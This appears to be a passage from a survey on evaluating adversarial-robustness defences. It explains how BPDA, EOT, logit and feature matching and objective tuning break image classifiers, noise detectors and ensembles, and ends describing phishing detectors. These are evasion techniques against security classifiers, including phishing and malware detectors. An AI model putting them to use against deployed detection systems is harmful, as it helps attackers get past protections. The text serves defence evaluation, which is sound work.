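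Tramèr and colleagues make the same argument about a network that rounds its logits very finely. Language models that store their numbers at low precision to save memory also round them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that attackers can get around this by preparing an input on a full-precision copy of the model. StepReLU, the stepped activation in some phishing detectors, poses a similar problem.

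Estimating gradients by finite differences takes 6,144 evaluations of the network for one PGD step on a CIFAR-10 image, two for each of its 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An attacker who knows which layer makes the gradients unusable can compute the step with one forward and one backward pass.

### The backward-pass approximation

Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let q be the troublesome layer and f the rest of the network after it. The attack works as follows:

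1. Choose a smooth function g whose output is close to that of q. For the rounding layer, g(x) = x will do.
2. On the forward pass, run the input through the real layer q and then through f.
3. On the backward pass, compute the derivative of f at q(x) as usual, but multiply it by the derivative of g instead of that of q.
4. Take a PGD step in the resulting direction and repeat from the new input, checking for success on the real system.

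For example, suppose the objective is f(u) = u²/100. At x = 52 the real layer outputs 50, so the objective is 25 and the derivative of f is 1. The true gradient is 1 × 0 = 0, but BPDA computes 1 × 1 = 1 and increases x. The objective stays at 25 until x passes 55, when the layer outputs 60 and the objective jumps to 36.

With the real layer on the forward pass, f receives the same values as in the deployed system. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence, and was many times less effective than BPDA on another defence, thermometer encoding. BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are approximate. BPDA is easy to apply. In the attack library that *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes, the user wraps the defence in one line of code and supplies the stand-in.

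Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, one for each of several thresholds. With ten thresholds, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry is a step function of the pixel value, and Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace its derivative with that of a ramp that starts to rise at the threshold. The designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust, probably because the designers generated the training examples with their own weak attack and the network was never trained against a stronger one.

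### How a poor stand-in overstates robustness

BPDA can also produce a false robustness figure. The defence BaRT applies a random series of changes to each image, such as cropping, blurring and compression. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each change. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested a version limited to changes with exact derivatives, which let them compare the stand-ins with the real thing. They used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and a budget of 16/255:

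| Gradient used for the image changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87% |
| Trained stand-ins | 65% |
| Identity, g(x) = x | 41% |
| Exact derivatives | 26% |

Attacks using the trained stand-ins overestimated the model's robustness by 39 percentage points and were weaker than attacks that treated every change as if it did nothing. On the nearly complete set of changes, attacks using trained stand-ins left the model with 52% accuracy, while attacks using exact derivatives where they existed and stand-ins only for the rest left it with 25%.

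Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitating network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much further. The imitating networks were trained on original images, but during the attack they received images that other changes had already altered. Training may also have found a poor solution. And because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of several changes, one bad approximation can ruin the product.

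A stand-in trained to match a layer's output won't necessarily have a useful slope. The function g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A simple, smooth stand-in can therefore be better than a more accurate one. An evaluator should keep exact derivatives wherever they work and try several stand-ins elsewhere, including the identity function.

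Some layers need a substitute on the backward pass even though they are differentiable everywhere. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a denoising network in front of a fixed, ordinary classifier and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The denoiser had only standard differentiable layers and changed images very little. On CIFAR-10, the combined model kept 88% accuracy under PGD, while the classifier alone fell to 0%. When the attack skipped the denoiser on the backward pass, the combined model's accuracy also fell to 0%.

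Software mistakes can have the same effect. Some defences clean each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, *DiffBreak* by Kassis and colleagues found that evaluations of such defences had computed incorrect gradients through these steps. The remedy was to compute the gradients correctly, which required no stand-in.

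### Averaging over randomness

If a defence draws new random numbers each time it runs, one gradient describes only one draw. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over n draws r₁ to rₙ:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(x, rᵢ), y )

The random-resizing defence had 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers reported. They dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%.

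Averaging may not be enough if the defence has other layers that make gradients hard to use, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* did. This defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and obtains class scores from several inner layers of one network. It combines the scores with CrossMax, which subtracts the largest score in each layer, then the largest for each class, and takes the third-highest result for each class.

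Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, built up their attack in stages, each including the changes before it. These are the results on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Plain mean in place of CrossMax during the search | 32.6% |
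| EOT added | 27.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3% |

Replacing CrossMax with the mean brought the largest drop, 21 points. The team used the mean on both the forward and backward passes and then tested the finished images on the real defence, so the advice to keep the real layer on the forward pass has exceptions. The first version of their attack had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the budget. After fixing it, they saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

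### k-Winners-Take-All

The defence with jumping layers mentioned earlier comes from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019). It replaces the usual activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to the output of each layer, with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer outputs 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 and k is 2, the activation passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 3.1, it passes on 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. Such jumps occur throughout the network, and the paper says that the function "purposely invalidates" the gradient.

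The version with the strongest reported results kept a tenth of the values in each layer. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a network with standard training and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated strongly instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's margin along a random direction and found level stretches separated by jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient gives the slope of one stretch but contains no information about the jump at its end.

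The final attack took 100 steps, each averaging over 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Their account of the averaging is ambiguous. The printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the perturbed points, but the text describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from finite differences. The distinction matters when a function has jumps. For the rounding layer, averaging any number of derivatives still gives zero. Comparing values of the objective does register the jumps, and the usual estimator of this kind is

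g(x) = ( 1 / (σ² M) ) · Σ δ · ( L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) )

Here δ is a random perturbation with standard deviation σ, and the sum covers M/2 pairs of opposite perturbations. A perturbation gets more weight the more it raises the objective compared with its opposite. The result estimates the gradient of the average objective around x, and this average is smooth even if the objective is not. With M = 20,000 and 100 steps, the attack takes two million evaluations per image, which is a lot of computation, but the threat model allows it.

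The designers ran their PGD attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, once per image. That was probably too few, but the 400-step run suggests that more steps alone would not have solved the problem, because each step still followed an unreliable gradient.

They had also tried transfer attacks, which prepare adversarial examples on one model and use them on another. Xiao and colleagues considered transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks of the same design can learn very different internal features when trained from different random starting weights. As a result, a perturbation often has to be much larger to fool both. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they could hardly have disproved a claim of 50% accuracy. Transfer works much better from a nearly identical model that is easier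 to attack, such as the version of *Ensemble everything everywhere* without CrossMax.

### Error-correcting codes

The next defence masked its gradients by accident. Verma and Swami (2019) gave each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. An attacker should have to change several bits at once to cause an error, which is meant to be difficult because each network learns a different task. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

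They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey. They took the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. No classifier can recognise a uniform grey image, so Tramèr and colleagues took the result as evidence of gradient masking and looked for the cause in the code.

Each network ended in a sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any score z to a number between 0 and 1. The code combined the outputs, took a logarithm and applied softmax. The cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm. The exponential in softmax cancels the logarithm before it, but computing both still causes numerical trouble. The sigmoid's derivative, s(1 − s), becomes zero at z = 20 because 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1. The derivative of log u is 1/u, which becomes enormous as u approaches zero.

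Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack in two stages:

| Changes to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 57% |
| Final sigmoids and the extra logarithm removed, margin loss instead of cross-entropy | below 20% |
| Separate search for each of nine wrong classes, five random starts each, success at any step counted | below 5% |

They don't report the effect of each change within a stage, so the margin loss, as well as the removed layers, may have contributed to the first drop of at least 37 points. The second stage used up to 45 searches per image and added at most 20 points to the drop. Without the first repair, many of those searches would presumably have started from a useless gradient.

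### Spiking neural networks

Engineers develop spiking neural networks for low-power chips. Each neuron adds up its input over several time steps and applies a step function, which sends a 1, or spike, when the total passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Because the step function has no useful derivative, training uses a smooth "surrogate gradient" in the derivative's place on the backward pass, and attackers have often reused the same surrogate.

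A surrogate that works in training may be poor for an attack, according to Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They mainly use the surrogate

g(u) = α / ( 2 · (1 + (παu/2)²) )

where u is the neuron's distance from its threshold and α sets the sharpness. A large α imitates the step closely, but leaves almost no gradient for a neuron far from its threshold. A small α keeps the gradient alive but describes the step badly. The new method sets α separately for each neuron, time step and image:

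α = ω / (average of |u| so far in the attack)

The constant ω controls how much of the gradient may vanish. It is typically about 3.1, so a neuron that usually stays 0.1 from its threshold gets α = 31, and one that stays 2 away gets α = 1.5. Using α = 31 for the second neuron would make its gradient about 19 times smaller. The full method also lowers α somewhat when the distance varies a lot. Wang and colleagues combine this method with a new version of PGD that uses past gradients, adapts the step size for each pixel and caps every step.

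They tested networks with 9 to 43 layers, four types of neuron and four forms of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. The budget was 8/255. The table gives attack success rates, with APGD as the search for the older methods:

| Adversarially trained network | Surrogate from training | Best earlier specialised method | New method |
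|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard neurons | 75.4% | 77.2% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel neurons | 78.5% | 69.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random input encoding | 59.6% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, standard neurons | 88.2% | 89.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 from event camera | 36.1% | 35.4% | 49.1% |

On the first network, the share of failed attacks fell from 24.6% to 11.6%, so more than half of the apparent robustness measured with the training surrogate was false. With parallel neurons, which have no reset after a spike, the share fell from 21.5% to 1.4%. The random encoding was an exception, because an earlier method combined with the new search did slightly better there, at 63.6%.

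On the first network, the new search reached 75.1% with the training surrogate, 84.0% with one well-chosen α for all neurons, and 88.4% with the adaptive method. An evaluator could therefore get about two-thirds of the gain without adaptation, by tuning one number. Earlier studies compared methods using only ten PGD steps. Here, success was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, so even the new figures may overstate robustness.

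### Attackers without gradients

Designers sometimes argue that masking is still useful because real attackers rarely have the model's weights, and searching without gradients takes effort. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) makes a form of this argument for a malware detector. One gradient-free attack succeeded in 24.3% of attempts with an average of 2,847 queries, and another succeeded in 18.7% with an average of 1,923. The paper presents these query counts as extra work the defence imposes on attackers without gradient access.

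A white-box attacker can restore the gradient by using BPDA or removing a layer. Attackers without white-box access can use score-based attacks, which need only the model's output scores, or decision-based attacks, which need only its final answer. Square, a score-based attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that even decision-based attacks can match gradient-based ones if run until they stop improving.

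Boytsov and colleagues measured how much protection masking gives against such attacks. In their ensembles, the system picks one of three networks at random for each query. These are accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with margins of error of up to six points:

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with finite differences | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | not run |
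| With denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Random choice of three with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

For the single network, masking stopped PGD but gave almost no protection from an attacker who could observe the scores. The objection is stronger for the ensembles, because a score-based attack compares the outputs for slightly different images, and random switching between networks makes those comparisons unreliable. This would make the attack harder for someone limited to queries, although better averaging might help them. But the denoisers added no protection here, since the ensemble of ordinary classifiers resisted score-based attacks equally well.

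The ensembles also show that surviving a gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness, since Square left them with 74% accuracy but BPDA left only 3%. Surviving a transfer attack is weak evidence too. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a spiking object detector, argues that the detector's gradients are informative partly because white-box attacks worked while transfer attacks had little effect. But transfer attacks often fail for other reasons, and the study leaves query-based attacks to future work.

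A designer may still want to claim protection against attackers who can only send queries. This threat model is narrower, and the claim should specify how many queries the attacker may send and what the system returns. Someone with a copy of a malware detector on their own computer can easily send it a few thousand queries. An online service that limits queries may make this harder, but then much of the protection comes from the limit. Athalye and colleagues consider a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

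## Attack the whole defence when it has several parts

Many defences add other parts to the network. A preprocessing step may change the input before classification, a detector may reject it, or several networks may vote on the answer. To succeed, an attack needs a single input that gets past every part.

The evaluator has three options for each part of the defence. The attack can include the part, so that the gradient passes through it on the way to the input. It can base its whole objective on the part, which makes sense if that part decides the outcome. Or it can leave the part out of the search. Tramèr and colleagues include every part they can, especially preprocessing. Targeting one part or leaving one out makes the search easier but relies on a guess about how the defence works. The evaluator checks that guess by running the finished inputs through the complete defence, and counts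 only the result of that test.

### Preprocessing

The compression defence mentioned earlier, by Bafna and colleagues, is meant to stop attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. It describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps the strongest patterns and rebuilds the image from them. It repeats this process several times, and the classifier trains on the rebuilt images.

If p is the preprocessing (here, compression) and f is the classifier, the system computes f(p(x)) for an input image x. The designers tested only images made to fool f alone. Compression stops those images from fooling f, but other images may still make f(p(x)) wrong.

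The designers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 changed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. Every step of the compression had a derivative, so they only had to rewrite it in a library that computes gradients automatically. They then ran an existing few-pixel attack, unchanged, on f(p(x)). It needed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. They used a fast untargeted version of the attack. Trying each wrong class in turn would have taken about ten times as long but needed even fewer pixels.

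Including the preprocessing is the obvious choice when it has a derivative. When it doesn't, BPDA can supply an approximate gradient.

### Randomness

An attacker facing a defence that draws random numbers wants an input that works on most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging of gradients introduced earlier, helps find one because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The random error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so averaging 100 draws gives a tenth of the error of a single draw. The attack has to average the gradients at each step before it changes the input.

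The Mixup Inference defence blends the input image with each of 15 others, giving the input a weight of 60%, and averages the logits. Its designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which is unlikely to work when each perturbation fails on its own. This attack left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.4% for an attack that ignored the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all 15 blends at each of 50 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the designers had measured for the same network without blending.

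ME-Net deletes random pixels and estimates the original image from the rest. Its designers used BPDA and restarted the attack many times, but each step followed the gradient for a single random deletion. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%. For an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same architecture, so adding ME-Net made the network weaker.

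Tramèr and colleagues then attacked ME-Net's classifier without the preprocessing, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. They concluded that training on damaged images had made the classifier slightly robust, and that a better attack on the whole system would gain little. Removing the preprocessing helped explain a result, although it did not produce the strongest attack.

EOT is useless if the defence has no randomness. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a wrapper that changes the probabilities a model returns, to mislead attackers who can only send queries. It always gives the same output for the same input. One of their two adaptive tests nevertheless averages ten outputs per input, and it succeeded on 24.0% of ImageNet images. The other, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded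 on 30.1%. The ordinary Square attack had succeeded on 33.8% with a limit on the change per pixel. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, they were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve. (With a limit on Euclidean length, Square succeeded on only 12.4%.)

The wrapper never changes which class has the highest probability, so a white-box evaluator can remove the wrapper and attack the model underneath. An attacker limited to queries can use a decision-based attack, which the wrapper does not protect against because the attack ignores the altered probabilities.

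### A score with four terms

Some defences calculate their answer from so many quantities that an attack on all of them is hard to optimise. Li and colleagues built a "generative" classifier from three networks. For each class, one network turns the image into a probability distribution over hidden vectors, and the system draws ten vectors from it. A second network tries to rebuild the image from each vector, and a third tries to predict the class. Each vector then receives a score:

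score = −(image error) − (label error) + log(prior) − log(posterior)

The last two terms measure how likely the vector is in general and how likely it is given this image and class. The ten scores together determine the logit of the class. A detector also rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual for the predicted class. Standard attacks had little success. They did not reduce accuracy to zero on handwritten digits even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey.

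Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms for the correct class with those for wrong classes, and found that only the label error differed much. A term that is equal for all classes doesn't affect which logit is largest, but its gradient can still misdirect the attack. They therefore ran PGD on the label error alone, with 100 hidden vectors per step instead of ten. The resulting images reduced the original system's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

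In an earlier attempt, the system's ordinary errors had looked like a weakness to noise. Accuracy on digits fell below 50% after a few thousand random perturbations per image, but the system also misclassified unaltered digits 5–10% of the time, because ten vectors gave an unreliable score. Even at a 5% error rate, submitting the same digit 50 times would produce at least one error with a probability of 92%. Using more vectors would solve this problem but slow classification. For a random defence, an evaluator should therefore measure how often each adversarial example works and compare this with the error rate on unaltered inputs.

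The label-error attack ignored the detector, which caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues tried to get past it by directly minimising the quantity it checks, but this was slow and didn't work. Feature matching did. The CIFAR-10 version doesn't process pixels directly but takes features Φ(x) from a separate, pretrained network. The attack picks a genuine image x* of another class and minimises

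L(x′) = ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x*)‖²

If Φ gives the altered image exactly the same features as x*, every later part of the system, including the detector, treats it like x*. The attack succeeded on every image. Because it targets the features on which all later parts depend, the evaluator doesn't have to model those parts separately.

On digit images, each adversarial example worked 90% of the time, and the remaining failures probably came from the system's randomness. Tramèr and colleagues then fixed the random draws and ran a PGD attack on the label error, stopping as soon as the detector accepted the image. This attack succeeded every time.

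### A detector that adds noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits change too much. They argue that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class.

Let y be the class that the network predicts, i any other class, and D(x) = z(i) − z(y) the difference between their logits. D(x) is negative because y has the larger logit. The detector calculates the average change in D over random noise δ:

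T(i) = E[ D(x + δ) − D(x) ] = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = E[ D(x + δ) ]

s₂ = −D(x) = z(y) − z(i)

It rejects the image if T(i) exceeds a threshold for any class i. It also rescales T for each pair of classes, but this doesn't matter for the attack. s₂ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and −s₁ is its average lead with noise, so T is the average amount by which noise reduces the lead.

Suppose the detector rejects images with T above 3, and the network classifies all of the following images as dogs. The numbers are invented, and i is the class "cat".

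| Image | s₁ | s₂ | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine dog | −7.5 | 8 | 0.5 | accepted |
| Cat altered by PGD | −18 | 30 | 12 | rejected |
| Cat with the smallest change that works | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | rejected |
| Cat altered by PGD with EOT | −29 | 35 | 6 | rejected |
| Cat with the logits of a genuine dog | −6 | 8 | 2 | accepted |

PGD maximises the wrong class's lead, so s₂ becomes abnormally large and noise removes much of the lead. An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just past the class boundary. s₂ is almost zero there, but noise often pushes the image back across the boundary, which makes s₁ positive.

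On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD's adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 0.2% of genuine images. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and used EOT over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of these adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 4.5% of genuine images. They also tried sending the gradient through the detector, but found EOT worked better.

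EOT makes the wrong class keep its lead under noise, which lowers s₁. But the objective still rewards a larger lead, so s₂ can grow, and the difference between the two leads may stay large. The averaging is correct, but the objective does not keep confidence at an ordinary level.

Tramèr and colleagues used logit matching instead. They chose a genuine image x* of another class and minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖², which gives the altered image x′ an ordinary value of s₂. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A much slower version of the detector, with ten types of noise, caught 10%, because each of its many checks has to be less strict to keep false alarms down.

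They then added EOT to the matching objective, so that the logits also resembled those of x* under noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, so the detector was more likely to reject a genuine image than an adversarial one. Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

Logit matching would probably fail if the network behind the detector were adversarially trained, because such training makes it hard to give an image the logits of another class with a small change. This failure would not show that the detector adds anything to the defence.

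### Weighting the classifier against the detector

Attackers often handle a detector by adding a penalty for detection to the usual objective, and must then choose its weight. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence edits one layer so that adversarial images produce a large value p(x) and genuine images a small one. If p(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the system tries to repair the image instead of rejecting it. It makes small changes that move the image's internal representation away from its current position and then towards the region typical of genuine images.

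Their adaptive attack maximises

L = CE(x′, y) − β · max( 0, p(x′) − τ )

where the weight β sets the penalty for detection. They tried four values on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. The figures are robust accuracies:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Without the defence | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

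A moderate penalty helps the attack, but a heavy one weakens it. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of the combined slope. Suppose raising a pixel increases the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.5 and p at a rate of 2. With β = 0.1, the combined slope is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the attack raises the pixel. With β = 1, it is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the attack lowers the pixel, which reduces p but also makes the correct class more likely. Accuracy without the defence also rises with β, which Wang and colleagues take as another sign of a weaker attack.

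The defence's robust accuracy is at most 27.2%, the lowest of these four values. The 34.7% at β = 1 adds no further information about the defence, since an attacker can choose another weight. Although accuracy rises after β = 0.1, the sweep may not have found the best attack. The tested weights are ten times apart, so a value such as 0.05 or 0.3 might do better. The best weight also probably differs between images. An attacker can run all four versions on each image and keep any that works, which can lower the figure but not raise it. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a suitable weight for each image.

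The objective also leaves out the repair step. It raises the cross-entropy of the image before repair, although the system classifies flagged images after repair. An attack can succeed by avoiding detection or by producing an image that the system still misclassifies after repair, and this objective covers only the first route. Including the repair step would require a gradient through three small sign-based updates, and BPDA is an obvious candidate for approximating it. Short PGD runs also seem too weak here. At a budget of 4/255, the defence kept 22.4% accuracy on scene recognition under PGD but only 8.2% under AutoAttack, and neither attack targeted the detector.

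Tramèr and colleagues sometimes avoided weighting the goals by pursuing one at a time. In the system of adversarially trained detectors, each class has its own detector, and the predicted class's detector must accept the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors of all wrong classes, but that detector might not belong to the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t, made the classifier predict t by a small margin, and then raised only t's detector score. If the classifier stopped predicting t, the attack went back to fooling it. This attack produced the fall from 30% to 11% mentioned earlier.

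Another detector applied two checks that seem to conflict. An image had to keep its class under noise, but also lie close enough to a class boundary for an attack to change its class quickly. To attack it, its designers combined four terms in one objective with hardly any weighting. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example and moved it back towards the original image, using a binary search to find a point that passed both checks. They found that such a point often exists.

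An attack with several goals does not always need separate weights for them. One defence for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result differs from the start of the full transcription. The designers' attack often failed even with no limit on the distortion, when it should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the two transcription goals needed separate weights, but their attack succeeded every time with equal ones. It steered both transcriptions towards the attacker's chosen phrase. Steering the shorter transcription towards the current full one, which changes during the attack, would have made the two goals conflict. The median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

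### Ensembles

When an ensemble averages the outputs of its networks, the evaluator can attack the whole ensemble as one network. The ensemble trained for diversity averages its outputs, and its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 0% at a budget of 0.01. The terms that reward disagreement between its networks are used only in training and don't affect inference, so the attack needed no new objective.

The designers' search took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which was too few to cover the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge only if all ten steps go the same way, and one that starts near the opposite edge would need almost twenty. This may be why PGD, which starts from a random point, did worse in their tests than a nearly identical attack that starts at the original image. Their third attack was of the same kind, so the agreement between the three added little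 evidence.

Some ensembles take a majority vote instead. EMPIR uses three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Suppose two of them give "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, while the third gives "cat" 100%. The system answers "dog", although the average probability of "cat" is 63%. An objective based on the average is therefore not consistent, but Tramèr and colleagues tried it first because it was simple. Their attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large. If the attack had failed, the objective would have been the first thing to change.

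Attacking a defence that picks a network at random for each query does not always require EOT. Plain PGD was enough against the random choice of ordinary classifiers described earlier. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to the networks' shared architecture, which let one perturbation fool them all. More diverse networks could withstand PGD without EOT. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but report that their redesigned error-correcting ensembles resist them better than ordinary ensembles do.

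The best attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) left out part of the defence. The defence uses CrossMax to combine the scores from different layers, because an attacker can sway a plain mean by pushing one layer's score very high. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' starting figure of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 comes from a somewhat smaller model, which they trained with the released code. Their CIFAR-100 model kept 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

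Replacing CrossMax with a mean during the search was the most effective step on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 34.6% under direct PGD to 22.2%. Both figures are for the complete defence, including CrossMax, so direct PGD had missed adversarial images that CrossMax kept it from finding.

Averaging over the defence's randomness and further tuning reduced the CIFAR-100 accuracy to 13.8%. A separate APGD attack reduced it to 15.9%. That attack began with three times the permitted budget and lowered it to the permitted level for the last 40% of the steps. Counting an image as robust only if it survived both attacks gave accuracies of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 images per dataset, so the sampling error alone is about three percentage points. They also don't cover the larger or adversarially trained models in the original paper.

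Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, had found the bug in the first version of this attack. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combined 54 layers. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because both the model and the attack were different.

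Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered images and chose from a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error. But two low-resolution images and a short list of answers are little evidence that this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their perturbations resembled the wrong class.

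## Re-test phishing and malware detectors

It is easier to judge whether altered malware is still malicious than whether an altered image still shows the same thing. As Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a file either behaves maliciously or it doesn't, and changing 100 bytes need not be more obvious than changing ten. The number of changed bytes or features is therefore only a rough measure of an attack's difficulty. A phishing page must still convince its visitors, but that allows far more changes than a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

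### How the phishing detectors work

A reference-based phishing detector keeps a list of well-known brands with their logos and genuine web addresses. If a page shows a bank's logo but its address doesn't belong to the bank, the detector reports the page as phishing. PhishIntention (2022) does this from a screenshot of the page, using three neural networks:

1. An object detector draws boxes around logos, input fields, buttons and other elements.
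2. A logo matcher turns each logo into a vector that reflects both its appearance and the text in it. The matcher compares this vector with those of 3,061 reference logos by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A similarity of 0.87 or more counts as a match.
3. A login-page classifier looks at the screenshot and the boxes, and decides whether the page asks for a username and password.

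DynaPhish (2023) builds on PhishIntention. If no reference logo matches, it searches the web for the brand and adds the logo it finds to the reference list. It also enters random credentials into login forms and reports the page if they work, since a genuine site would reject them.

The designers expected attacks on these networks, so they replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with a stepped version called StepReLU:

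ReLU(x) = max( 0, x )

StepReLU(x) = max( 0, α · ⌈x/α⌉ )

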